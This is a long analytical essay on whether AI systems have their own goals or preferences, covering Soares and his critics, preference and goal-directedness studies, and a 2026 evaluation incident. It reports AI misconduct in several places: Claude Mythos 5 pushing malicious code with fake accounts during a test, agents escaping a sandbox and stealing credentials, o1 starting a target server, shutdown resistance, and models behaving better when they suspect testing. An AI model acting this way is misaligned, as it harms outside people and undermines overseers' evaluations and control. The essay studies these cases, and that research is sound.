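Another reply is that the wanting may belong to the whole system rather than to the model inside it. A "scaffold" is ordinary software that calls a language model repeatedly, for example to make a plan, criticise it, carry out a step and review the result. The model may answer each question without aiming at anything beyond a good answer, while the scaffold keeps every question directed at the same outcome. One commenter suggested drawing one box around the model and another around the model and scaffold together; only the second contains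 something that keeps returning to a target.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, accepted this but found it reassuring, because the engineers who write the scaffold choose what it aims at and can read the model's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. He compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term. A developer could train an AI for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work on how well it seemed to serve the project. The AI might then care about producing an hour's work that looks good to the rater rather than about the result in six months. Greenblatt conceded that this method might perform worse than training on final results, and that the argument would be less reassuring if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than the engineers' design.

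The commenter who suggested the boxes also described how such a system could still become dangerous. As problems get harder, letting the system deal with more obstacles by itself becomes more efficient, so its owners keep giving it more freedom to act. If this goes on long enough, the whole system could be dangerously good at reaching targets, even though the neural network inside it never had any. The commenter thought developers had good ways to avoid this outcome, which depends on people handing over one decision after another. Bau (2026) similarly treats the idea that AI might one day do all our "wanting" for us as a matter of who decides rather than what the machines can do.

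### Some target or other

Soares made a second claim, for which he said he had even less argument. An AI trained to achieve X has to pursue something persistently, but it needn't be X. Early humans had children because they wanted sex, food and friends, and aliens watching them might have concluded that they were trying to maximize their number of descendants. Humans later invented birth control, which let them have sex without having children. Soares expects a trained AI to end up with a similar mix of goals that went along with the intended one during training, and to treat its makers as another obstacle when they try to shut it down.

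A reader doubted that attentive aliens would have made this mistake. An Egyptian medical papyrus from about 1850 BCE contains recipes for contraceptives, and people had probably been trying to avoid pregnancy for as long as they had understood its cause. If so, the aliens could have distinguished the preference ordering they attributed to humans from the one humans held much earlier, by watching for people who had sex while trying to avoid pregnancy.

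Soares's defenders used this second claim against Christiano, who had shown that a system might help with X without wanting X. They answered that the question was whether it could do so without wanting anything at all. A person who answers a hard question usually does it for some further reason, such as being paid or wanting to look clever, and the defenders expected the same of an AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions.

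That inference seems too quick, because a person keeps those further reasons from day to day, while a model's target may last no longer than its task. One commenter distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one. Searching for a way to reach a goal is a useful subroutine, and a program can call it often without having a single goal that governs everything it does. Another commenter pointed out that a machine built to explain solutions needn't carry them out, and wouldn't if doing so interfered with explaining.

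A machine that only gives advice isn't necessarily harmless. To design a working fusion power plant, it would have to foresee obstacles and revise its plans about as well as an agent does. A third commenter therefore worried that Soares's test depends too much on how engineers have connected the AI to the world and too little on what happens inside it. The same planning program could fail the test while it only prints advice and pass once someone connects it to a robot.

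### The overturned chessboard

Soares allowed that chess programs show some wanting, since they reach checkmate however their opponents play. A commenter pointed out that if he turned the board over, swapped some pieces or refused to make the program's moves for it, the program would do nothing to stop him. If the program still wants to win, then we can't infer from this kind of wanting what AIs will do in the real world. If it doesn't, then a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting.

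The best answer is that wanting can have limits, and the program's wanting, like Deep Blue's ranking, is limited to the board. A reader who gave this answer contrasted the program with a model that has learned from all available human data and can output any text. If developers trained that model with extreme pressure never to lose at chess, it might find methods outside the game.

The critic thought the result would be an ordinary language model that was also very good at chess. The reader then admitted that the example was badly chosen, because the surest way to avoid losing is not to play. A program playing Tetris did this on a small scale when it learned to pause the game just before it lost.

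The near-tautology can establish only that each of these systems copes with the obstacles that were present in its task. One reader began to make this exact by noting that if a system achieves X with some probability, the obstacles that defeat it can't have a higher total probability than its rate of failure. An agent that finishes 95 per cent of its projects must therefore be able to handle everything except obstacles that arise in at most 5 per cent of them. If its users cancel one project in two hundred, it could have this record whether it always stops at once or resists. The reader concluded that if Soares's claim is trivial, it has only trivial consequences, and that an argument for risk needs further assumptions.

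One such assumption would be that skill at overcoming ordinary obstacles carries over to human interference. It might, because a model that has learned to get around broken servers and locked files may treat a withdrawn permission the same way. This is a testable claim about how training generalizes.

### What each argument for goals would establish

Because of the same difficulty, Grace doubts that economic demand, training and pressure towards consistency all lead to the kind of goal-directedness that would make most goals deadly.

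There is economic demand for systems that work out how to reach an objective, because they save their owners the planning. But a system that would do anything to achieve its objective would be hard to use safely, since its owner could rarely state the objective well enough. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. The most profitable AI may therefore be only as goal-directed as it needs to be to be useful. She adds that this would probably still be more goal-directed than is good for society, as some of the harm would fall on people other than the owner.

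The pressure towards consistency may not lead where people expect either. Grace imagines a mind that ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still go in a circle. She suspects most corrections would work better, but doesn't know.

Even an argument about the right kind of goal-directedness shows only that there is some pressure toward it. Measurement is needed to find out how strong that pressure is and how much goal-directedness would be disastrous. Soares's argument has the same limitation. It gives a reason to expect more persistence as tasks get longer, but not the amount or kind that would lead an AI to resist its users.

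### Fortnow and the brain

In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of the book on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects to attributing wants to computers at all. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, an idealized device that reads input, uses a memory, follows simple instructions and produces output. Such a device can be extremely hard to understand, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like. But Fortnow says we shouldn't take our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. He says that if an AI seems to pursue goals, that is "a property of its training".

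Several readers asked whether brains do anything other than compute. If brains only compute, then computation can produce things that at least strongly appear to have desires. Otherwise, Fortnow needs to explain what else brains do. One reader suggested that human-like behaviour such as flattery might make Dennett's intentional stance a better guide to language models than a description of their instructions.

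The reply about brains refutes the claim that something that follows instructions can't want anything, but it doesn't show that any existing program wants something. Yudkowsky and Soares could also accept that an AI's goal-seeking is a property of its training, because they say the danger comes from training. If training has made a machine persistent, it can be hard to stop even without richer desires.

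Fortnow's complaint about the order of the book's argument is better. He says the third chapter argues only that we can reason about AI as though it had wants, but later chapters treat a superintelligent AI as having preferences and acting in its own interest. Christiano makes a similar charge. Fortnow worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

### Since agents began to do long tasks

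Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of progress to make AIs more driven. They accept that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much initiative if a simple drug is enough. They think cancer is more likely to need a persistent and strategic AI, and ageing more likely still.

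They say that the effect had already begun with o1, which OpenAI had trained on general puzzle-solving rather than hacking. In a computer-security exercise, the server that o1 was supposed to break into hadn't started. o1 found a way to start it so that it would hand over the secret text. This is persistence in Soares's sense, but the testers had set the goal of getting the text.

Sceptics have continued to side with Christiano. In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026), Drexler describes current models as having "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. He notes that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival, while developers adjust a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, so training doesn't directly reward a model for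 staying in existence.

Drexler grants that AIs can behave in goal-directed ways, whether from reinforcement learning or from imitating the people in their training data. But he argues that large projects don't require a single machine with lasting goals. Some models could draw up plans, people could choose which plan to use, other models could carry out limited tasks, and others could check the results.

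He also says the burden of proof favours his side, since his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he need only show that some designs don't. That would be right if his opponents claimed safe designs are impossible. But many people build AI, and a warning about what they will build can be correct even if some designs are safe, as long as the dangerous ones are common or powerful enough to matter.

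In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry says the word "goal" is misleading. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same across contexts and are tied to self-preservation, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of AIs. He writes that AIs will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks them anything. That is true of a model that nobody is running, but we can't infer from it what an agent will do in the middle of a long job. Boudry's two categories also leave out the most disputed case, a machine that has no survival instinct but pursues the same target in every context.

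The AI Futures Project defended talk of drives in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). Krier, who works at Google, had accused the group of assuming that capable AIs must each have their own drives. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the group replied that people inside the leading AI companies also talk about models' motivations, because doing so is "useful and predictive". This is a good reason to attribute a preference ordering to a model, but it leaves open whether the ordering would stay the same under a new prompt, which was Christiano's concern.

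Readers of Boudry's essay cited more recent evidence. One wrote that agents could pursue goals for about an hour and that this limit was doubling roughly every seven months, so it would reach a full working day in 21 months. Another cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This reader said the agents stole credentials and moved their operation between public services over a weekend without human help, and considered this a working form of self-preservation.

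Agents could do all of that to finish a task that somebody had set. If so, the incident is evidence that the agents were persistent, not that they had a goal their users hadn't chosen. It should still worry anyone who relies on Christiano's distinction to feel safe, because a prompt that sets an agent's goal without making it respect the limits of its test environment gives the user only part of the control that the distinction requires.

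The growth in task length can't settle the dispute, since both sides expected it. In 2023 the AI researcher Alex Turner tried to find a prediction that could. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 AIs would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85 per cent confident that AIs as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it, or about 60 per cent for both. Another commenter replied that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like" and that this would take several scientific discoveries. Turner thought a panel of people could judge it well enough for a bet. The date has passed, but they never agreed in that exchange on how to test whether an AI is tool-like.

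Changing an agent's goal halfway through a day's work would be a more direct test. If agents drop the old goal completely, and still do so when their tasks take months instead of days, that would support Christiano and Drexler. It would support them further if groups of models did as well with humans making the decisions as single agents did acting freely. Grace describes a possible world like this, in which some AIs try to make Walmart profitable and others direct traffic, but they rarely do anything shocking, and training never produces an agent that nobody meant to build.

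Soares's view would gain support if agents kept working towards an old goal after their users had replaced it, and did so more often as they became able to manage longer tasks. It would also gain support if a model kept bringing about the same unrequested outcome under different prompts. A sceptic writing in Human Progress argues that experiments so far suggest the opposite, because models that resist shutdown under one wording comply under another. That is fair evidence against a fixed aim of staying on. But a user who can't tell which wording will produce resistance doesn't have much control either, and experiments on models' preferences have to distinguish a fixed aim from unpredictable responses to wording.

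Agents that negotiated and traded for their own benefit, rather than for a person or company, would be stronger evidence of wanting. One of Soares's readers said in 2023 that he didn't expect AIs to do this reliably until they wanted things.

All these tests are less informative if an agent can conceal its goals. In 2023, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt were both reassured that people could read models' written reasoning. Kokotajlo was already studying how that might fail, for example if training led a model to use euphemisms when reasoning about whether its goals matched its makers'.

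## Tests for preferences in language models

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers, which they can't do with a marble or a thermostat. The answers are hard to interpret because the model learned to write from people who had preferences of their own. Similarly, someone who has read thousands of restaurant reviews could rank dishes they have never tasted, and even a perfectly consistent ranking might reveal nothing about their own tastes.

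Consistent answers aren't enough to show that a model holds a preference ordering. The ordering should also predict what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Some part of the model should encode the ordering, and changing that part should change the model's choices, just as rewriting a few memory cells sends Flint's robot to a different spot. To support a warning about machines with goals of their own, the ordering must also persist when the user gives a new instruction.

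### Fitting a utility function to answers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answers fit a single ranking. The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

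They then fitted two numbers to each outcome, an average utility and a variance that allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model picks one outcome over another depends on the gap between their averages divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. Suppose receiving a kayak has an average of 0.5, receiving a horse has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The gap is 0.5 and the divisor is 1, so under a normal distribution the model has a 69 per cent chance of choosing the kayak. With a gap of 2, the chance would be about 98 per cent.

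Mazeika and colleagues' fit uses only 1,000 numbers to describe preferences across the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. They checked it against answers they had not used to produce it, and its accuracy rose with the size of the language model. An ordering that predicts new answers from so few numbers meets the requirement Yudkowsky set for a preference in 2008.

Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer as models grew larger. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average of its possible results.

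Another experiment used 20 situations in which one state tends to lead to another, such as hard work leading to promotion. Larger models ranked the earlier states roughly as someone who cared only about the final states would. When the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the pattern disappeared. This suggests that the rankings draw on learned information about cause and effect.

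All of this evidence consists of answers to a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The ranking therefore predicts answers to a different kind of question from those used to derive it, though the models still only stated a choice and did not have to act on it.

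### How stable the answers are

The fitted utilities would mean little if they depended on trivial features of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questionnaire on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and with answer labels other than A and B. They also placed the questions within long stretches of software-engineering text. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

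The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose option A, whichever outcome was listed first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to pick one option. If a model always answers A, averaging over both orders counts this as a fifty-fifty split between the outcomes. Utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict new answers better.

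That is a sensible way to remove a bias towards one answer letter, but it can't distinguish a model that compared two outcomes and found them equal from one that never compared them. Adding "no preference" as a third answer would help. An indifferent model should choose it for the pairs where it had fallen back on a letter. If the model also chose it for pairs where its forced answers had looked decisive, the forced choice would have produced much of the measured preference.

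Answers can also vary widely when models reason at length. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked several models questions about AI safety, repeating each question at least 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time to one question about being disconnected. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing from a set of options, their answers varied more on questions that led to longer reasoning.

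These results don't contradict the stable utilities, since Mazeika and colleagues averaged over many short answers and fitted a variance to account for the remaining variation. A model's average preferences can be stable even if its individual choices are hard to predict. The average is therefore of limited use to someone relying on a single long run of an agent.

### A ranking inside the network

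Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities in the models' internal activity. They trained linear probes, formulas that take a weighted sum of this activity, to predict an outcome's utility when a model processed a description of it. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

A simple formula can therefore recover much of the ranking from the network, but this doesn't show that the network uses the ranking to choose. Even a model with no preferences of its own would have to represent how good or bad people consider an event to predict human writing, because people write differently about kayaks and asteroids.

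One could test whether the encoded ranking causes the choices by altering the activity that the probe reads and checking whether the choices change to match. Mazeika and colleagues mention methods of this kind only as future work. Instead, they had a language model play panels of six citizens, with profiles from US census data, and retrained a small version of Llama 3.1 on about 10,000 of the panels' judgments. On new questions, the Llama model's agreement with the panels' majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

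The model's answers to open questions still matched its highest-utility option 30 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent before. This is some evidence that one ranking lies behind both kinds of answer, because otherwise changing one kind should have broken its link with the other. The evidence isn't strong, because the model already agreed with the panels on most questions, so many of its old answers to open questions would have matched the new ranking too.

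### Whose ranking the answers express

Some other results from Mazeika and colleagues make it harder to say that the ranking is the model's own. To compare models with politicians, they told Llama 3.3 to answer as particular people, using prompts that began with lines such as "You are Joe Biden". The correlation between utilities was 0.98 for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 for the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump.

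One network can therefore produce several different orderings, and a few words in the prompt determine which one. Christiano made the same point about a model that plans for X or for Y on request. A defender could reply that an actor who plays Macbeth still has his own preferences, and that the model's own ordering is the one it produces without a role prompt. But developers train models to play a helpful assistant, so answers given without a role prompt may express that character. The reply would be more convincing if traces of the default ordering appeared in every role, including those that should suppress it.

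The best-known findings concern the trade-offs GPT-4o would make. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to its utility for saving different numbers of people from each country, then calculated which numbers had equal utility. On this calculation, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say GPT-4o may deny favouring one country over another if asked directly.

The ten-to-one ratio depends partly on the shape of the utility curve. Utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so going from ten lives to a hundred adds only as much utility as going from one to ten. Such a flat curve turns a modest difference in score between two countries into a large difference in lives. The direction of the bias may be real, but the ratio suggests an exchange that GPT-4o would make, and the experimenters did not observe it making any.

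Mazeika and colleagues also had models rate descriptions of futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rate a future lower the more strongly they held the preference that it reversed. The risk argument depends on a preference ordering that resists its own replacement, but the researchers say these results don't show current models actively resisting changes. A model can rate a future low without doing anything to prevent it.

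*Utility Engineering* supports the view that it is useful to attribute a preference ordering to the models it tested, since a utility function predicts their answers well and predicts the larger models' answers best. The probes make it plausible that the models hold such an ordering internally. The study doesn't show that such an ordering guides an agent's work or that it would persist after a change of role.

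### Effort and ability

A model that fails at a task may lack the skill or may not be using the skill it has. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't distinguish between these two causes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by measuring each model's abilities first.

The score is a model's actual improvement over random choices, divided by the improvement it would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

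In one task, a model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, though each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.2, but its towers average only 16.1. It gains 1.1 centimetres over a random pair, out of the 2.2 its skill allows, so it scores 0.5. A model that measured badly but used all its skill could score 1 with lower towers.

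To estimate what full use would achieve, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a builder who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed highest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted a passage from Wikipedia.

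Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most models failed to use their full abilities on at least some tasks, and every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

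The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and in a similar order in a separate test where a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made things worse, but a large gap remained even with encouragement.

Everitt and colleagues call the shortfall a lack of goal-directedness and compare it to slacking. Some of it could be a lack of ability, because remembering to measure carefully in the middle of a bigger project is itself a skill. The researchers ruled out the length of the text as an explanation and found that the models nearly always had the right general plan. The remark by Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most persuasive evidence, because the model had the better method available and didn't use it.

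Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short. Everitt and colleagues point out that this background aim could conflict with stacking blocks precisely, much as an animal's need to save energy can conflict with its search for food. If so, the models would be trading off the goal in the prompt against their own preference ordering, which gives some weight to finishing early. This is a guess, because the experiment measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt.

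*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a similar attempt to control for ability, using an agent that moves around grids. The agent coped when the researchers changed a grid without making it harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal on the way. But its behaviour was also affected by features that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task, which an agent firmly directed at its goal should ignore.

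Both studies support saying that one model tries harder than another, which is useful to know, especially if the difference carries over to new tasks. Neither study shows that a model has a preference ordering of its own, because the experimenters chose the targets, as Legg and Hutter's examiner does. The results also date quickly, since agents that finish a day's software work must be making much fuller use of their abilities than a model that did not measure a block twice.

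### Wrong goals and random errors

If a model held a preference ordering that its developers didn't intend, its mistakes should lean in a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues looked for this pattern by dividing errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts.

Suppose two thermostats are each meant to keep a room at 20°C. One always produces 22°C, and the other produces 18°C half the time and 22°C the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first thermostat's error is all bias, and an observer might reasonably say that it is aiming at 22°C. The second's error is all variance, because its average temperature is exactly 20°C. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first thermostat scores 0 and the second scores 1.

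Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, general-knowledge questions and software repairs, and measured how much of the models' error came from variance. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder problems take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same problem. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual had more variance in their errors than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

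The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. Total error still fell, with bias shrinking faster than variance.

For a more direct comparison, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks finished closer to that point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

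Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One of their reasons is that very few of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimizing anything, so we should not expect AIs to become optimizers without considerable effort. But training has produced models that can add, even though very few of the possible responses to a sum are correct, and developers are making a considerable effort to train models that reach goals.

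The tasks also limit the conclusion, because they all had known right answers and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right things. The researchers say that if training rewarded the wrong thing, bias from that source would come to dominate as models improved. Soares worries about this case, in which a more capable system would pursue the wrong goal more precisely.

A model whose errors vary may still have a target, just as an archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye is probably aiming at it. The proportion of error due to variance can also rise while failures become rarer, as it did for some of the hardest questions.

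Combining several attempts is one way to reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias didn't change. They note that an agent acting in the world often can't combine attempts, because it can't undo its first one. But it can often check its work, and they expect other methods of correcting errors to help too.

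*The Hot Mess of AI* is evidence against models having a stable wrong goal on tasks like these. It doesn't support the claim that models hold a preference ordering, or justify attributing one to them that differs from what their developers intended. It provides little evidence about models whose training rewarded something their developers didn't want.

### The Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set various models a computer-security challenge, giving them access to the open internet and turning off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test in July 2026, in 10 of 122 runs. Researchers could then replay the situation and question the model mainly responsible.

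UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic counted nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

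Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs, which shows a difficulty with treating variance as the absence of a goal. If each of those runs is scored 1 and the rest 0, and 0 is always the right score, the average squared error is 0.21. Bias accounts for only 0.04 of this and variance for the other 0.17, so almost 80 per cent of the error counts as incoherence. The result would be the same for any failure that occurs in a fifth of runs, even if the model methodically pursued a goal in each of them.

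Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises Anthropic's findings as "severe overreach and dishonesty". "Overreach" seems the right word, because Mythos 5 pursued the goal the evaluators had set, solving the challenge, by means they hadn't sanctioned. Like the Hugging Face break-in, this is evidence of persistence towards an assigned goal, not of a goal the model formed itself.

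### What Mythos 5 did and what it said

AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in July, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

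An observer will infer from the model's actions that it ranks solving the challenge above leaving a stranger alone, but will probably infer the reverse from its answers. Before choosing between these rankings, the observer should check whether they really conflict.

Mythos 5 may rank people's safety first but have held a false belief, like Levine's delivery drone with the wrong map. If it believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it could attack him without wishing harm to anyone. However, it frequently attacked in situations where it would say, if asked, that the victims were real. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a direct question may have made the model reconsider something it had assumed while it worked.

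The reasoning about simulation may also have been an excuse, which Mythos 5 produced because it was already heading for the attack. The invalid justifications fit this well. One could test it by comparing otherwise similar runs with and without the claim that the people were simulated, or by removing that claim from the model's reasoning partway through. If Mythos 5 attacked just as often without the claim, then the claim wasn't what permitted the attack.

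The answers may also reveal less about preferences than they seem to, because "This would harm real people" is a statement about consequences. A driver who is late for work can sincerely agree that speeding endangers pedestrians, and speed anyway. Inferring a preference ordering from the answer requires assuming that whoever calls something harmful would rather avoid it. That assumption is normally safe with people, but a model could predict the harm perfectly and give it no weight. On this reading, Mythos 5's answers show what it knows, which doesn't conflict with how it acts on that knowledge.

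The ordering in the actions is therefore more plausibly the model's own, at least while it works as an agent. The evaluators supplied the target, but they didn't tell Mythos 5 to pursue it at a stranger's expense, so its way of trading the task against other people's interests must have come from its training. Similarly, if a courier runs over a cyclist to deliver a package on time, the company chose the address but not the driver's disregard for the cyclist.

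Mythos 5 may not have ranked harm at all, just as a robot vacuum cleaner that swallows a ring hasn't ranked dust above jewellery, because it doesn't distinguish between them. The model could tell the researchers about the harm when they asked, but this doesn't show that the harm affected its decisions when they didn't ask. If it attacked less often as the harm grew, or when an equally easy and harmless route was available, then harm would have some effect on its choices. Its frequent attacks in situations it called harmful suggest that harm had little effect, provided that it assessed those situations the same way while attacking.

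It is also possible that neither ordering is the model's own in general. Llama 3.3 ranks policies one way in the role of Sanders and another way in the role of Trump. Mythos 5 may similarly have one ordering when it answers questions about ethics and another when it is deep in a technical task. Each ordering would then be real in its own setting, and there would be no further fact about which one the model really has.

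The ordering in the model's actions matters more to someone deciding whether to let it work freely on a task. "It will put the task ahead of bystanders" predicts the replays better than "it avoids harming real people" does. The incident therefore supports attributing this ordering to the model as a way to predict its behavior. It is weaker evidence that the model holds the ordering internally, because nobody has located that trade-off inside it, and no evidence that Mythos 5 has a goal that would outlast the challenge.

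In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often and remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might behave like Mythos 5 when they think nobody is testing them.

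Suspicion of a test can't fully explain why the models behaved differently. Mythos 5 attacked while reasoning that the people weren't real, and the newer models held back while remarking that the situation was a test. If similar beliefs go with opposite behaviour, the models must differ in some other way. The newer models may care more about strangers, or they may just be more inclined to behave well when tested, and counting attacks in a simulation won't show which.

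Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that harms people only when it thinks they are imaginary will still harm real people it mistakes for imaginary ones. In July, Mythos 5 made that mistake about the maintainer of a real software project.

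## The risk argument when an observer supplies the ordering

An observer can predict from replays of the Mythos 5 incident that the model will put its task ahead of bystanders, but nobody has found that ordering inside the model. Parts of the five-step risk argument may still work even if nobody ever finds an ordering inside any AI and every preference in the argument is one that an observer has attributed.

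### "You are still dead"

Yudkowsky would say that it hardly matters who supplies the ordering. In *Optimization*, he called the notion of a "powerful optimization process" necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could help or harm humanity on a global scale. He argued that if a machine's outputs hack into the internet, build molecular machinery and wipe out humanity, "you are still dead", even if someone insists that the machine is mechanical and therefore "not really intelligent".

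He is right that the harm doesn't depend on the label. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) gives a small physical example. Physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field, and the spheres joined into snakes that moved around, picked up stray spheres, and grew longer and faster. A journalist wrote that the thing "acts hungry". Ordinary physics explains everything it does, and it picks up stray spheres whether or not it is hungry.

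But Yudkowsky's story begins with the lethal output already on its way and gives no reason to expect it. To predict what a mind will do, Yudkowsky combines, in the same post, a belief about how powerful the mind is with a belief about what it prefers. The more powerful he thinks it is, the more confidently he expects outcomes that rank high in its preference ordering. From the machine's power alone, he can infer that it can hit a small target, but not which target. So an attributed ordering is good enough for the risk argument only if it predicts well, including in situations unlike those the observer inferred it from.

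Yudkowsky's claim that an AI must be good at steering to do much harm is also doubtful, because people could put one that steers poorly in charge of something dangerous. A program that misreads radar data and reports a missile attack could cause a war without steering towards one.

### Patterns that nobody wrote down

Daniel Dennett, who named the intentional stance, also gave the best reason to take attributed orderings seriously. His *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that an attribution that predicts well picks out something real, even if no part of the system encodes it. It compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A ship's centre of gravity is not one of the ship's parts, but shipbuilders have to account for it to keep the ship from capsizing.

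Like Yudkowsky, Dennett looked for a description shorter than a full list of the data, but for Dennett the pattern exists whether or not anyone can find that description. He imagined Martians who could predict the stock market by tracking every particle on Wall Street. If they never noticed that people were buying and selling, he said, they would be missing something perfectly objective.

He illustrated this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell becomes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise becomes off. Some shapes move across the grid, and in principle people could use them to build a computer of about ten trillion cells that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells a few hundred thousand times. It would be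 much quicker, though a little riskier, to work out the best move and assume the computer will play it.

This example supports Dennett less than it seems to, because the chess program running on the grid could contain a way of scoring positions. If it does, the program does encode the ordering, in a form that is hard to read. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought something like this must always be true. In his view, we can predict people's behaviour from their beliefs and desires because these are structures in the brain, although slips and accidents blur the effects we observe. He thought that without such structures, nothing would explain why our predictions succeed.

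Dennett replied that order can come from many small details, none of which contains the rule. He generated a picture by scattering black dots around five positions, so that they faded gradually into white. A simple program then picked tiny groups of three dots at random and recoloured each group to match its majority. Sharp-edged bars began to appear, although no step in the program referred to edges. In the same way, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

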